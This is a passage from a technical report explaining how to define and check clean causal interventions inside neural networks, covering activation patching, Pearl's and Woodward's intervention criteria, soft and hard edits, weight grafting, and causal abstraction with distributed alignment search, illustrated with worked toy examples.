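# Defining and Verifying Clean Interventions Inside Neural Networks

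## A forward pass as a structural causal model

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers, called activations. One complete computation from input to output is a forward pass. Mechanistic interpretability studies what a trained network computes during this process, and much of its evidence comes from one kind of experiment, in which researchers overwrite an activation partway through a forward pass, let the pass continue, and check whether the output changes. If it does, they usually conclude that the activation helped cause the original output. Causal theory has a well-developed account of when an experiment supports such a conclusion, and that account begins with the structural causal model.

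### Setting a variable and observing it

A structural causal model, a formalism Judea Pearl introduced, consists of exogenous variables U, whose values come from outside the model; endogenous variables V, whose values the model determines; and a set F of equations, one for each endogenous variable. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* gives Pearl's full definition, which also includes a probability distribution over U. The exogenous term in an equation is called a disturbance.

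The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill. Four variables are exogenous: whether the gas is connected, where the knob stands (0 to 3), whether someone presses the igniter, and whether there is meat on the grill. Three equations do the rest:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

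With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, all three endogenous variables equal 3, and the meat comes out well done. We intervene on the flame by replacing its equation with Flame = 1 and leaving the other two equations alone. Solving the system again gives a flame of 1 and rare meat, while the gas level stays at 3, because the intervention changes the flame's effects but not its causes. Pearl writes this operation as do(Flame = 1).

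Someone who sees a low flame learns something about the knob, because the flame got its value in the usual way, but someone who forces the flame low learns nothing about the knob. The conditional probability P(Y = y | X = x) can therefore differ from the interventional probability P(Y = y | do(X = x)), and the same encyclopedia entry gives an example where they differ widely. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on migraines. Yet the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she ate a banana and 0.12 given that she did not, because eating a banana is evidence of the deficiency. If someone makes her eat a banana or abstain regardless of her potassium level, what she eats is no longer evidence of the deficiency,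 and the probability of a migraine is 0.26 in both cases.

### The network as a set of equations

A feedforward network already has the form of a causal model. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2),

where X is the input, H1 and H2 are two layers of hidden activations, and Y is the output. Here U = {X}, V = {H1, H2, Y} and F = {f1, f2, f3}. Nothing inside the network is random, so once the input is fixed every other value follows, and the input is the only exogenous variable. The operation do(H2 = h) means ignoring f2 for one forward pass and handing h to f3. In code this takes a line or two.

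Observing a network's internal state is different from setting it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If an internal state h predicts refusals very well, that shows only that an observer could decode refusal from h. An earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both h and the refusal, while h itself has no effect on the outcome. To test whether h affects refusal, the analyst has to replace h with a fixed value, leave the rest of the computation intact, and compare refusal rates. In their view, even a large difference shows only that intervening at this place changes refusal under the conditions tested, not that h is *the* refusal mechanism.

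The analyst chooses how finely to divide the network into variables. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann, et al., 2024) surveys the units that researchers intervene on, from single neurons to full layers, and treats the whole computation graph as a causal graph. Whole layers make poor targets in a simple chain like the one above. If the analyst overwrites all of H1 with its value on another input, Y becomes the network's output on that other input, since X reaches Y only through H1. The informative experiments overwrite part of a layer and leave the rest unchanged.

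A typical transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, the *residual stream*, for each token position. This vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer adds its output to it. *Attention heads* carry information between positions. Each one reads from the residual stream at some positions and adds what it has read at another. A *feature* is a direction, subspace or learned coordinate of the activations that researchers treat as a variable, usually because it seems to track something recognisable, such as text in Arabic. A *sparse autoencoder* finds candidate features by learning a dictionary of directions and rewriting each activation as the sum of a few of them plus a reconstruction error. Researchers hope that rarely active directions will also be ones that people can interpret.

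### One patching experiment, step by step

The most common way to intervene on such a model is activation patching, or interchange intervention, which overwrites an activation with the value it took on a different input. The standard example is a sentence in which one of two names appears twice and the model has to supply the other. The version below uses GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, and prompts from the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library that gives access to a model's activations. A logit is the score a model gives a candidate next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The measure here is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

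1. *Source run.* Run the model on "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and store its activations. The logit difference is 3.337, which makes "Mary" about 28 times as probable as "John".
2. *Base run.* Run the model on the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". The right answer is now "John", and the logit difference is −3.202.
3. *Overwrite.* Run the base prompt again. At the start of a chosen layer, replace the residual stream at one token position with the vector stored from the source run at the same layer and position. Then let the remaining layers run as usual.
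4. *Compare.* Take the logit difference of this patched run and express it as a share of the gap between the two unedited runs: (patched − base) / (source − base).

The gap here is 6.539. A hypothetical patched run with a logit difference of 0 would score 3.202 / 6.539, or 0.49, which would naturally suggest that the patch had carried over about half of the source run's preference. Subtracting one logit from the other cancels any constant added to every logit, since such a constant doesn't affect the model's probabilities. It also cancels the contribution of any parts of the model that merely favour names over other words, since those should raise "Mary" and "John" alike.

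Some results are known before running the experiment. Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at the second mention of a name, so a patch at that position turns the base run into the source run and scores 1. A patch at any earlier position replaces a vector with an identical copy and scores 0. After the last layer, only a patch at the final position affects the score, because the model computes its prediction from that position. The results for the layers in between have to be measured. *Attribution Patching* reports a sweep over all layers and positions for nearly the same pair of sentences. In the early layers, the effect is at the repeated name. During layers 7 and 8, it moves to the final token without appearing at any token between them.

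Those layers contain a known mechanism, first described by Wang and colleagues in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). As *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) summarises it, four heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal to the residual stream at the last token that essentially directs attention away from the repeated name. The Name Mover heads, in layers 9 to 11, use this signal to copy the other name to the last position. Wang and colleagues had found three of these heads with a narrower form of patching that follows only a head's direct path to the output. Patching any of the three sharply reduced the logit difference.

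Nanda cautions that the sweep shows where the information about the second name is, but not what the network does with it. The sweep also cannot reveal anything the two prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

There is a trap in the vocabulary. Papers on patching speak of a "clean run" and a "corrupted run", and "clean" there describes a prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call "The Eiffel Tower is in" the clean prompt, because its answer is the one under study, and make the corrupted prompt by swapping in "The Colosseum" or by adding random noise to the encoding of the landmark's name. The word carries no verdict on the edit. Nor does it even settle which run supplies the activation, since Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe experiments in both directions: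 *denoising* copies from the clean run into the corrupted one, and *noising* copies the other way. "Source run" and "base run" name the two roles directly and leave "clean" free to describe interventions. (Even these words are not safe everywhere. Asiaee calls the run under edit the source and the other one the donor.)

### A network small enough to check by hand

GPT-2 small has far too many activations for anyone to follow them all, so it helps to have a network in which every consequence of an edit is visible. This one has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. It copies them into two internal variables, a = x1 and b = x2, and computes

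y = ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(a − 1),

where ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns everything else into 0. There are only four natural runs.

| x1 | x2 | a | b | First unit: ReLU(a + b − 1) | Second unit: ReLU(a − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

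The network computes AND, so y is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The first unit alone produces this output. The second unit, ReLU(a − 1), is 0 on all four runs, so deleting it would not change the output of any run without an intervention.

Even here, observing a = 1 and setting a = 1 can give different results. Suppose the inputs always arrive as equal pairs, half of them (0,0) and half (1,1). Whenever a is 1, b and y are also 1, so P(y = 1 | a = 1) = 1. Under do(a = 1), b still follows x2, which is 1 only half the time, so P(y = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 1/2.

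Patching behaves here as it does in larger models. With (1,1) as the source run and (0,0) as the base run, copying only a gives a = 1 and b = 0, so y stays at 0. Copying only b also leaves y at 0. With the roles reversed, copying a 0 into either variable lowers y from 1 to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda also use an AND gate to show that denoising can miss components that noising finds. The results differ because denoising tests whether a is enough to produce the output, while noising tests whether the output needs a.

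### Why an exact edit can still fail

Physical interventions often affect more than their target. Someone who pours kerosene on a grill to set the flame may well soak the meat too. Neural networks seem to be free of this problem. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's smallest variables "with perfect precision and accuracy", which students of weather, brains or economies cannot do. When a program overwrites one activation, the later layers apply their usual equations to the new value, as the do-operator prescribes. So far, any exact overwrite of an activation seems to be a clean intervention.

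Researchers are seldom interested in a single number. They usually want to study a concept, such as which name came up twice, and Geiger and colleagues stress that networks are thought to spread such concepts over overlapping sets of activations. If so, replacing an activation's whole equation disturbs every concept that shares that activation. The edit sets the activation exactly, but the activation may not be the variable in the analyst's hypothesis.

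The state in which the edit leaves the network also matters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) observes that causal experiments on networks assume the states they create are realistic for the network, and that researchers often don't test this assumption. Some experiments multiply the value of a feature by as much as 15. In the two-input network, setting a to 2 is as exact as setting it to 1, but it switches on the second unit, which none of the four natural runs does. The edit correctly shows what the equations give at a = 2, but it is suspect as evidence about how the network computes AND.

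As a working definition, a clean intervention is an edit that sets the intended variable to the intended value, changes nothing else except through that variable, and so supports the causal claim that the analyst wants to make. An edit to a single neuron meets the first two conditions almost automatically, but an edit to a concept that researchers have read into the activations does not. For such a concept, the analyst needs to know what makes a direction in the residual stream a variable that can be set, and whether any edit can change one concept without changing another that shares the same activations. Testing whether anything else changed requires a standard of comparison and a way to check activations that nobody thought to examine. Even when the output matches the prediction, the analyst still needs to know how the edit produced it and whether the network would have produced it the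 same way without the edit.

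## What makes an intervention atomic

An atomic intervention forces one variable to a fixed value and leaves every other mechanism unchanged, as do(Flame = 1) did to the gas grill. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, calls it the simplest type of external intervention.

In Pearl's opening example, farmers fumigate their soil to control eelworms and so raise their oat yields. When the farmers choose which plots to treat, their choice depends on last year's eelworm population. An experimenter who assigns the treatment deletes only the equation for that choice.

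The joint distribution over all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable, P(x | parents of X), where the parents of X are the variables that directly determine it. An atomic intervention that sets X to a value removes X's factor, keeps the rest, and gives probability zero to every outcome in which X has a different value. When the two-input network's inputs are always equal, do(a = 1) removes the factor that ties a to x1 and keeps the one that ties b to x2, so y is 1 only half the time.

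Authors use "atomic" in different ways. Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2019), in *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning*, stress that Pearl's atomic intervention forces a variable to take one value, whereas a randomised experiment gives it a distribution of values. Geiger and colleagues call any intervention atomic if it targets a single variable, whatever it does to that variable. This report uses Pearl's sense, in which patching a single activation is atomic in each run, even if the researcher draws the source runs at random and the experiment as a whole is therefore randomised.

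### Modularity

Deleting one equation makes sense only if the others can stay as they are. This assumption goes by the name of modularity, and econometricians call equations that satisfy it autonomous. The philosopher James Woodward, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, explains autonomy roughly as the possibility of disrupting each mechanism without disrupting any of the others. He also shows, with an example in algebra, that the assumption adds something no observation can supply. With numbers put in, it runs as follows. Suppose that

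Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V,

where U and V are disturbances. Substituting for Y turns the equation for Z into Z = 7X + W, with W = 3U + V. The rewritten system has exactly the same solutions as the original. If X = 1 and both disturbances are 0, each gives Y = 2 and Z = 7. Now force Y to 0. The original system gives Z = 1, and the rewritten one still gives Z = 7. They describe the same data and different mechanisms.

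A neural network's equations are written down, so researchers don't have to guess which system of equations is correct. They couldn't identify it from the natural runs alone. For example, without its second unit, the two-input network gives the same four outputs, but at a = 2 and b = 0 it gives 1 instead of 2. Modularity also holds when a researcher overwrites an activation, because the later equations don't change. It is less certain to hold when a researcher edits the weights. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so editing a weight matrix ordinarily changes an equation at every position at once.

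### Woodward's four conditions

Pearl's definition requires every other mechanism to stay intact, including the one that leads from X to its effects. Woodward worries that this is circular if the experiment is meant to find out whether X has those effects. The worry hardly matters for a raw activation, because the code specifies the mechanism. But when X is a concept such as "which name came up twice", the researcher is trying to establish the link from concept to output, so a definition that doesn't assume that link is more useful.

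Woodward's alternative describes whatever does the setting. Call it I. In the form familiar from his book *Making Things Happen* (2003), I is an intervention on X with respect to an outcome Y if it meets four conditions:

1. *Control:* I causes X.
2. *Cut-off:* I cuts X off from its other causes.
3. *No bypass:* if I affects Y at all, it does so only through X.
4. *Independence:* I is independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X.

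The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a slightly different list, from Woodward's work with Christopher Hitchcock. It combines control and cut-off into the requirement that I be the only cause of X. It also states independence more fully, requiring that no cause that affects Y by another route influence I, and that the intervention not change the values of Y's other causes.

Two examples from the same entry show how an intervention can fail these conditions. In the first, an experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing, but they recover faster because of the placebo effect. Giving the drug affects recovery by a route other than the drug itself, which violates the no-bypass condition. In the second, atmospheric pressure drives both a barometer's reading and the weather. An experimenter sets the dial by hand, but checks the pressure first and sets the dial to match. The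 dial still predicts storms, although it doesn't cause them, because the experimenter's choice depended on the pressure.

### Hard, soft and more general edits

Researchers can learn from changing a variable without cutting it off from its causes. Eberhardt and Scheines (2006), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, distinguish "hard" from "soft" interventions and point out that randomly assigning a variable's values is sometimes impossible or unethical. A hard intervention on income would give everyone in a study the same income whatever their job. A soft one might add 500 dollars a month to each person's income, which would still depend on their job.

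Geiger and colleagues define three kinds of intervention that fit neural networks. A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. A soft intervention replaces it with a new function, which may still depend on the variable's causes. An *interventional*, the most general of the three, is a rule that takes the old mechanism and returns a new one.

In the toy example, X is a digit from 0 to 9 and Y is true when X is greater than 5. Setting Y to true regardless of X is a hard intervention. Replacing Y's equation with "Y is true when X is at most 5" is a soft intervention. The rule "negate whatever Y's equation says" is an interventional. Applied once to this model, the soft intervention and the interventional have the same result. Applying the soft intervention again changes nothing, but applying the interventional again restores the original equation.

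Steering behaves like the negation rule in this respect. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to an activation to push the model towards some behaviour, such as refusing requests. The edited activation's new equation is the old one plus the vector, so the edit is soft. But the recipe refers to the old equation, so applying it twice adds the vector twice. Overwrites don't accumulate, because each one replaces the previous value.

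| Edit | What takes the place of the old equation | Kind | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing a neuron | The constant 0 | Hard | That neuron |
| Patching a whole layer | The layer's vector from the source run | Hard | The whole layer, as one variable |
| Patching a subspace | The source run's values inside the subspace, the base run's outside it | Hard on the subspace; an interventional on the neurons | The coordinates of the subspace |
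| Adding a steering vector | The old equation plus a constant vector | Soft | Nothing: the activation still follows its causes |
| Replacing weights | A different function of the same inputs | Soft | Nothing: the component still responds to its inputs |

Zeroing is a form of ablation, which means disabling a neuron or group of neurons. Millière and Buckner call ablation the simplest kind of intervention on a network in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. The boundaries between the rows for patching are partly conventional because, as Grant and colleagues observe, patching one neuron is the same as patching a subspace that lies along that neuron's axis. Asiaee describes an edit closely related to replacing weights, which swaps the computation of a group of units for an affine map (a linear function plus a constant), and classes it as soft.

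### Editing the mechanism instead of the activation

For some purposes, a hard intervention removes too much. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of a language model retrieve a fact learned through fine-tuning (further training on new material). If a researcher patches the residual stream late in the model, at the last token, the patch also discards whatever attention had already brought to that position. The researcher then cannot tell whether a component there retrieves the fact itself or passes on what earlier components retrieved.

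Overwriting an activation severs it from its causes, as Woodward's cut-off condition requires. Nief and colleagues object to this. Severing is appropriate for asking what happens when the activation has a certain value, but they were asking what a component does with the input it receives, so the input has to be kept.

The method takes two copies of a model, one pretrained and one fine-tuned, and runs text through a mixture of them. For each weight matrix c and token position t, a switch γc(t) selects the pretrained weights if it is 0 and the fine-tuned weights if it is 1. An ordinary weight swap would change a matrix at all positions, but this switch can differ from one position to the next, so a researcher can use the fine-tuned weights at an actor's name and the pretrained weights everywhere else.

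They fine-tuned four models (Llama 3, Pythia 2.8B, GPT-2 XL and Gemma 1.1) on invented facts about which actors appeared together, using 1,000 synthetic records for each dataset. A typical test gave the model one actor's name and had it predict the co-star. An answer counted as correct if the right token was among the model's five most probable. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token made the model nearly as accurate as the fully fine-tuned one. Using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy near zero. In some models and sentence templates, one of the two places was enough, which suggests that the model can attach the fact to the name while processing the name, or retrieve the fact just before answering.

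Grafting is also imprecise, because fine-tuning changes more than the facts. A model trained on thousands of sentences about co-stars also learns the form of those sentences. To separate the two, Nief and colleagues trained a second model on sentences that named each pair of actors in one order only. Language models that learn "A starred with B" generally fail to learn "B starred with A", so this model could do the task but had not learned the answer in the direction tested. They then grafted weights onto it from a model trained on both orders. In Gemma and Llama, the fact-specific step at the last token depended mainly on the matrix that writes attention's output to the residual stream and on the feedforward networks, the parts of each layer that process every position separately. Geva and colleagues had earlier found that disabling attention did more harm than disabling the feedforward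 networks. But the two experiments test different things, because grafting locates the new fact in a model that can already do the task, while disabling attention also removes the ability to do the task.

The grafted models sometimes put most of their probability on common tokens such as "the". Nief and colleagues suspect this happens because mixing components that encode the fact with others that don't leaves the model uncertain. That seems plausible, and it means replacing weights can itself produce an unfamiliar internal state, since a fine-tuned component may receive input from pretrained components it was never paired with in training.

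Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, make a similar proposal at a finer grain. They keep the input fixed and move the weights of a single attention head or neuron from an instruction-tuned model into its base model. They score each transplant by the share of the gap between the two models that it closes, measured on an internal direction associated with following instructions. For attention heads, they move only the query and output weights, because in some models several heads share their key and value weights. Moving those shared weights would also alter the other heads, so the intervention would not be modular. They don't assume that the two models differ only in the capability under study, so a high score shows that a head's new weights help to restore the direction, but not what else those weights do.

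### Testing a write to a tensor

A researcher patches a model by writing to a tensor, an array of numbers that holds activations. Let I be that write, X the variable the researcher means to set, and Y the output.

If X is a single activation, control and cut-off hold by construction. The write puts a number in its slot, and the number that earlier layers computed for that slot no longer plays any part. The no-bypass condition holds as well, since later layers have no access to the write except through the slot. (Adding a steering vector gives control without cut-off.)

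The no-bypass condition becomes doubtful when X is a concept. In the earlier prompts about John and Mary, the repeated name is John in the source run and Mary in the base run. A researcher might patch the last token's residual stream after layer 8 and describe the edit as changing which name is repeated. But both prompts mention John first, so the repeated name is the first name mentioned in the source run and the second in the base run. The patched vector may carry this position as well as the name. If later layers use the position, some of the effect reaches the output without passing through the variable the researcher named.

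An intervention is *fat-handed* if it also changes other causes of the outcome Y by a route that does not pass through the target. Pouring kerosene on a grill to raise the flame is fat-handed if the kerosene also soaks the meat. The patch just described is fat-handed too if the position matters to the output. A vector can carry other information without making the patch fat-handed, as long as none of that information affects Y. An edit can therefore be fat-handed for one output and acceptable for another.

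An atomic intervention can change other causes of the outcome, as long as they change only because the variable it sets has changed. In the two-input network, setting a to 0 in the run (1,1) lowers the first unit from 1 to 0, which lowers y. The change in the unit is part of the effect of a. But a researcher who means to set only a might copy both a and b from the run (1,1) into the base run (0,0). This raises y from 0 to 1, and the researcher wrongly concludes that a = 1 is enough to turn the output on. Under the proper intervention, do(a = 1) with b left at 0, y stays at 0.

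Making the same edit in a run where the target already has the value to be written can expose the mistake. In the base run (1,0), copying both variables from (1,1) leaves a at 1 and still raises y from 0 to 1, so the change cannot have come through a. The same check is possible with the prompts, since "When Mary and John went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to" repeats the same name as the base prompt, but in the other position. If patching from this prompt changes the output, the vector carries something besides the identity of the repeated name. An unchanged output would be weaker evidence that it carries nothing else, because the extra information might matter only when the name also changes.

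Independence can fail even when every write is atomic, because it depends on how the researcher chooses what to write and where. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether some activation causes a model to refuse requests. They copy it from refused prompts into some base prompts and from answered prompts into others, matching each source to a base on a similar topic. The base prompts that receive the "refusal" value are then more likely to be ones the model would have refused anyway, so refusals would be more common in that group even if the activation did nothing.

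The two-input network shows how large the error can be. Suppose the four inputs are equally common and the researcher wants the average effect of b on y. Forcing b to 1 gives y = 1 in half the runs, and forcing it to 0 gives y = 0 in all of them, so the effect is 1/2. Now suppose the choice of sources sets b to 1 only in runs where a is 1, and to 0 only in runs where a is 0. The measured difference is then 1. With the opposite pairing it is 0. Both results are wrong even though every write was exact. Unlike a medical researcher, someone studying a network can avoid this error by running the same base prompt twice, writing b = 1 in one run and b = 0 in the other, and comparing the outputs.

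### Atomic with respect to which variables

The same act can be atomic or fat-handed, depending on which variable we treat as its target. In Pearl's farming example, assigning fumigation to a plot is an atomic intervention on the treatment, and everything that follows is an effect of that treatment. But it is a fat-handed intervention on the eelworm population, because fumigants may also help or harm the oats directly.

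This limits how much finer tools can help. In *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* (2026), David Reber recalls that he and his colleagues offered weight grafting as a fix because patching interventions "weren't surgical enough". He now thinks such fixes miss an earlier problem, because researchers have to define their variables before causal inference can begin, and making an edit fine-grained does not make it valid. He also thinks only human judgement can settle whether a variable means what its name suggests. Even if he is wrong about that, the variables still have to be defined first, since none of Woodward's conditions can be checked until someone has said what X is.

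How to choose coordinates for X is a question in itself, but a small model from Geiger and colleagues shows that the choice decides which edits are atomic. The model computes AND from two inputs, x1 and x2, and stores them in two neurons after rotating them by 20 degrees:

y1 = 0.94 x1 + 0.34 x2 and y2 = −0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2.

The output rule undoes the rotation, so the network still works correctly. Patching the first neuron alone, from the run (1,1) into the run (0,0), changes y1 from 0 to 1.28 and leaves y2 at 0. This intervention is atomic relative to the neurons. But rotating the neuron values back gives a stored value of 1.20 for x1 and 0.44 for x2, so the patch changes both variables, to values they never have in a natural run. Setting the stored x1 to 1 while leaving x2 at 0 requires writing to both neurons together, 0.94 to the first and −0.34 to the second.

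## Which variable is being set: neurons, directions and learned concepts

The rotated AND network was easy to edit correctly because its designers chose the angle. In a trained network, nobody knows the right coordinates in advance, and the features researchers find often aren't at right angles to each other. An instruction such as "set this feature to zero" can then mean several different edits.

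Take a layer with two neurons and two feature directions of length 1, d1 = (1, 0) and d2 = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the activation is h = 2 d1 + 1 d2 = (2.6, 0.8), and a researcher wants to set the first feature to zero. Subtracting 2 d1 leaves (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out d1, or removing everything that lies along it, leaves (0, 0.8). This equals −0.6 d1 + 1 d2, so if the feature's value is the coefficient of d1, the projection has set it to −0.6.

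The two edits use different definitions of a feature's value. One is the coefficient, the amount of d1 that goes into h, which is 2. The other is the reading, the dot product of h with d1, which is 2.6. A later unit whose weights point along d1 would receive the reading. The two numbers are guaranteed to agree only when the directions are perpendicular. The coefficient depends on d2 as well as on h and d1. If we replace d2 with (0, 1), the same activation is written as 2.6 d1 + 0.8 (0, 1), and the coefficient of d1 rises from 2 to 2.6.

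Someone who chooses the reading as the variable to set still has to say what stays fixed while it changes. Projection keeps the second neuron at 0.8. Keeping the reading along d2 at its old value is just as reasonable and gives (0, 2.75).

| Edit | Activation | Coefficient of d1 | Coefficient of d2 | Reading along d1 | Reading along d2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
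| Subtract 2 d1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Project d1 out | (0, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Zero the reading along d1, keep the reading along d2 | (0, 2.75) | −2.06 | 3.44 | 0 | 2.2 |

A later unit that reads along d2 receives 2.2 before the subtraction and 1.0 after it, although the coefficient of d2 never changed. Whether this counts as a side effect depends on what the second variable is. If it is the coefficient, nothing has gone wrong. The unit receives 0.6 times the first coefficient plus the second, so the drop of 1.2 is an ordinary effect of the variable the researcher set. If the second variable is the reading, the subtraction changed two variables at once, and it is fat-handed for any output that depends on that reading. "Set feature 1 to zero" is therefore incomplete until the researcher has named the other coordinates. (Sparse autoencoders usually have more directions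 than there are neurons, so their coefficients cannot all vary freely, which is a further difficulty.)

### Swapping in transformed coordinates

A complete set of coordinates defines an invertible map, which converts each activation h into a list of numbers z and any such list back into exactly one activation. To edit a variable, a researcher transforms the activation, overwrites the variable's coordinates, and applies the inverse map. Grant and colleagues describe this as activation patching in a transformed basis. They reserve some coordinates for activity that does not affect behaviour.

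Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call the operation a distributed interchange intervention. With a single source run it is

h_new = R⁻¹(P0 R h_base + P1 R h_source),

where R is the change of coordinates, P1 keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero, and P0 does the opposite. Each further source run adds a term of its own. The definition allows any invertible R, but the experiments use rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles.

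Their own small example is a close relative of the rotated AND network:

h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2 and h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2, with the answer "true" when h1 + h2 is above 1.8.

Suppose a researcher thinks that h1 stores x1, and copies h1 from the source run (1,1) into the base run (0,1). If the guess is right, the network should now output "true", as it does for (1,1). But h1 becomes 0.60 while h2 stays at 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 gives "false". If the researcher undoes the rotation first, the source activation becomes (1,1) and the base activation becomes (0,1). Copying the first coordinate from source to base then gives (1,1), and rotating back gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

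### Matching a network to an algorithm

That test compared the network with a small algorithm, "store x1, store x2, return their AND". Causal abstraction is the general theory of such comparisons. It uses two maps. The state map τ takes a full state of the network to a state of the algorithm. The intervention map ω takes an edit of the network to an intervention on the algorithm. For every edit i that the analyst allows, the maps must satisfy

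τ(Run(network under i)) = Run(algorithm under ω(i)).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) introduced this requirement as "exact transformation". The definition also requires ω to preserve order, so if one edit extends another, its translation must extend the other's translation.

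Beckers and Halpern, in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), compared several versions of the idea and found constructive abstraction the cleanest. It divides the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for leftovers, and τ computes each of the algorithm's variables from its group. This grouping doesn't work for concepts that share neurons. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover such concepts by allowing an invertible change of coordinates before the grouping.

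Whether the two-input network computes AND depends on the maps and on which edits are permitted. Suppose τ sets A to 1 when a is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, and treats b and y the same way. Then ω takes do(a = 1) to do(A = 1), and every edit that writes a 0 or a 1 passes the test for AND. But ω also takes do(a = 2) to do(A = 1). In the base run (1,0), the algorithm then returns 0, while the network returns 2, which τ translates as 1, so the test fails. If τ is instead defined only for the values 0 and 1, do(a = 2) has no translation, and AND is a correct abstraction again.

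The map ω also determines which edits count as setting a concept. An edit realises an intervention on the algorithm if ω maps the edit to that intervention. If ω maps both the subtraction and the projection from the opening example to "feature 1 = 0", the two edits must have the same effect on every variable in the algorithm. If they don't, at least one of them realises something else, or the algorithm is wrong.

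Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report a score. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output, once translated, equals the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. In the example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues, there are 16 pairs of a base and a source. The rotated coordinate gets all 16 right. The neuron h1 gets 15 right and fails only on the pair worked through above. Its IIA of 0.94 would look excellent in a table of results, even though the neuron mixes both inputs. A network that always answered "false" would get 12 right, because only four pairs call for "true".

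### Learning the coordinates

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses this comparison to find R. The researcher proposes an algorithm, chooses a layer, and decides how many dimensions each variable gets. The network and the algorithm both stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts only R, to minimise

the sum over base inputs b and source inputs s of Loss(network's output on b after the swap from s, algorithm's output on b after the swap from s),

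where the loss is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives high probability to the algorithm's answer. Wu and colleagues, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), removed one of the manual choices by learning the number of dimensions as well.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a three-layer network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two stand in the same relation (equal or unequal) as the last two. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer of a 16-neuron version, where the best result for groups of whole neurons was 0.73. In the third layer, DAS scored 0.50, about what guessing would give. All these scores come from the data DAS trained on.

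Their second network was BERT, a 2018 language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". In the ninth layer, DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails the other, again with an IIA of 1.00. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace, which split it into two parts that stored the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Later layers could compute the relation from these identities. When they tried to split the first network's equality variable in the same way, the IIA reached only 0.51. The perfect score on BERT therefore did not establish which variable the swap was setting, and they needed the second rotation to determine it.

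### Why every algorithm can fit

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two circuits that show what becomes possible when many kinds of map are allowed. Both solve the equality task with four binary inputs, A1 to A4. The two-step circuit computes B1 (whether A1 equals A2) and B2 (whether A3 equals A4), then outputs whether B1 equals B2. The other circuit also computes whether A1 equals A2 and stores the result in D1, but never uses D1. Its second variable, D2, computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs, and the output copies D2.

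We can translate the second circuit by letting B1 be D1 and letting B2 be 1 when D1 and D2 are equal. This map is invertible, and B2 has the correct value on every input. To set B1 to 1, the translation prescribes two changes: hold D1 at 1, and replace D2's equation with "are A3 and A4 equal?". The output then matches what the two-step circuit predicts. Overwriting D1 alone would never have changed the output, so any change comes from replacing D2's equation, which ω counts as part of setting B1.

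Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom has almost no limit. Their theorem has five premises:

1. *Countable inputs.* The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. *No lost information.* Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. The paper proves that transformers with random real-valued weights have this property with probability 1.
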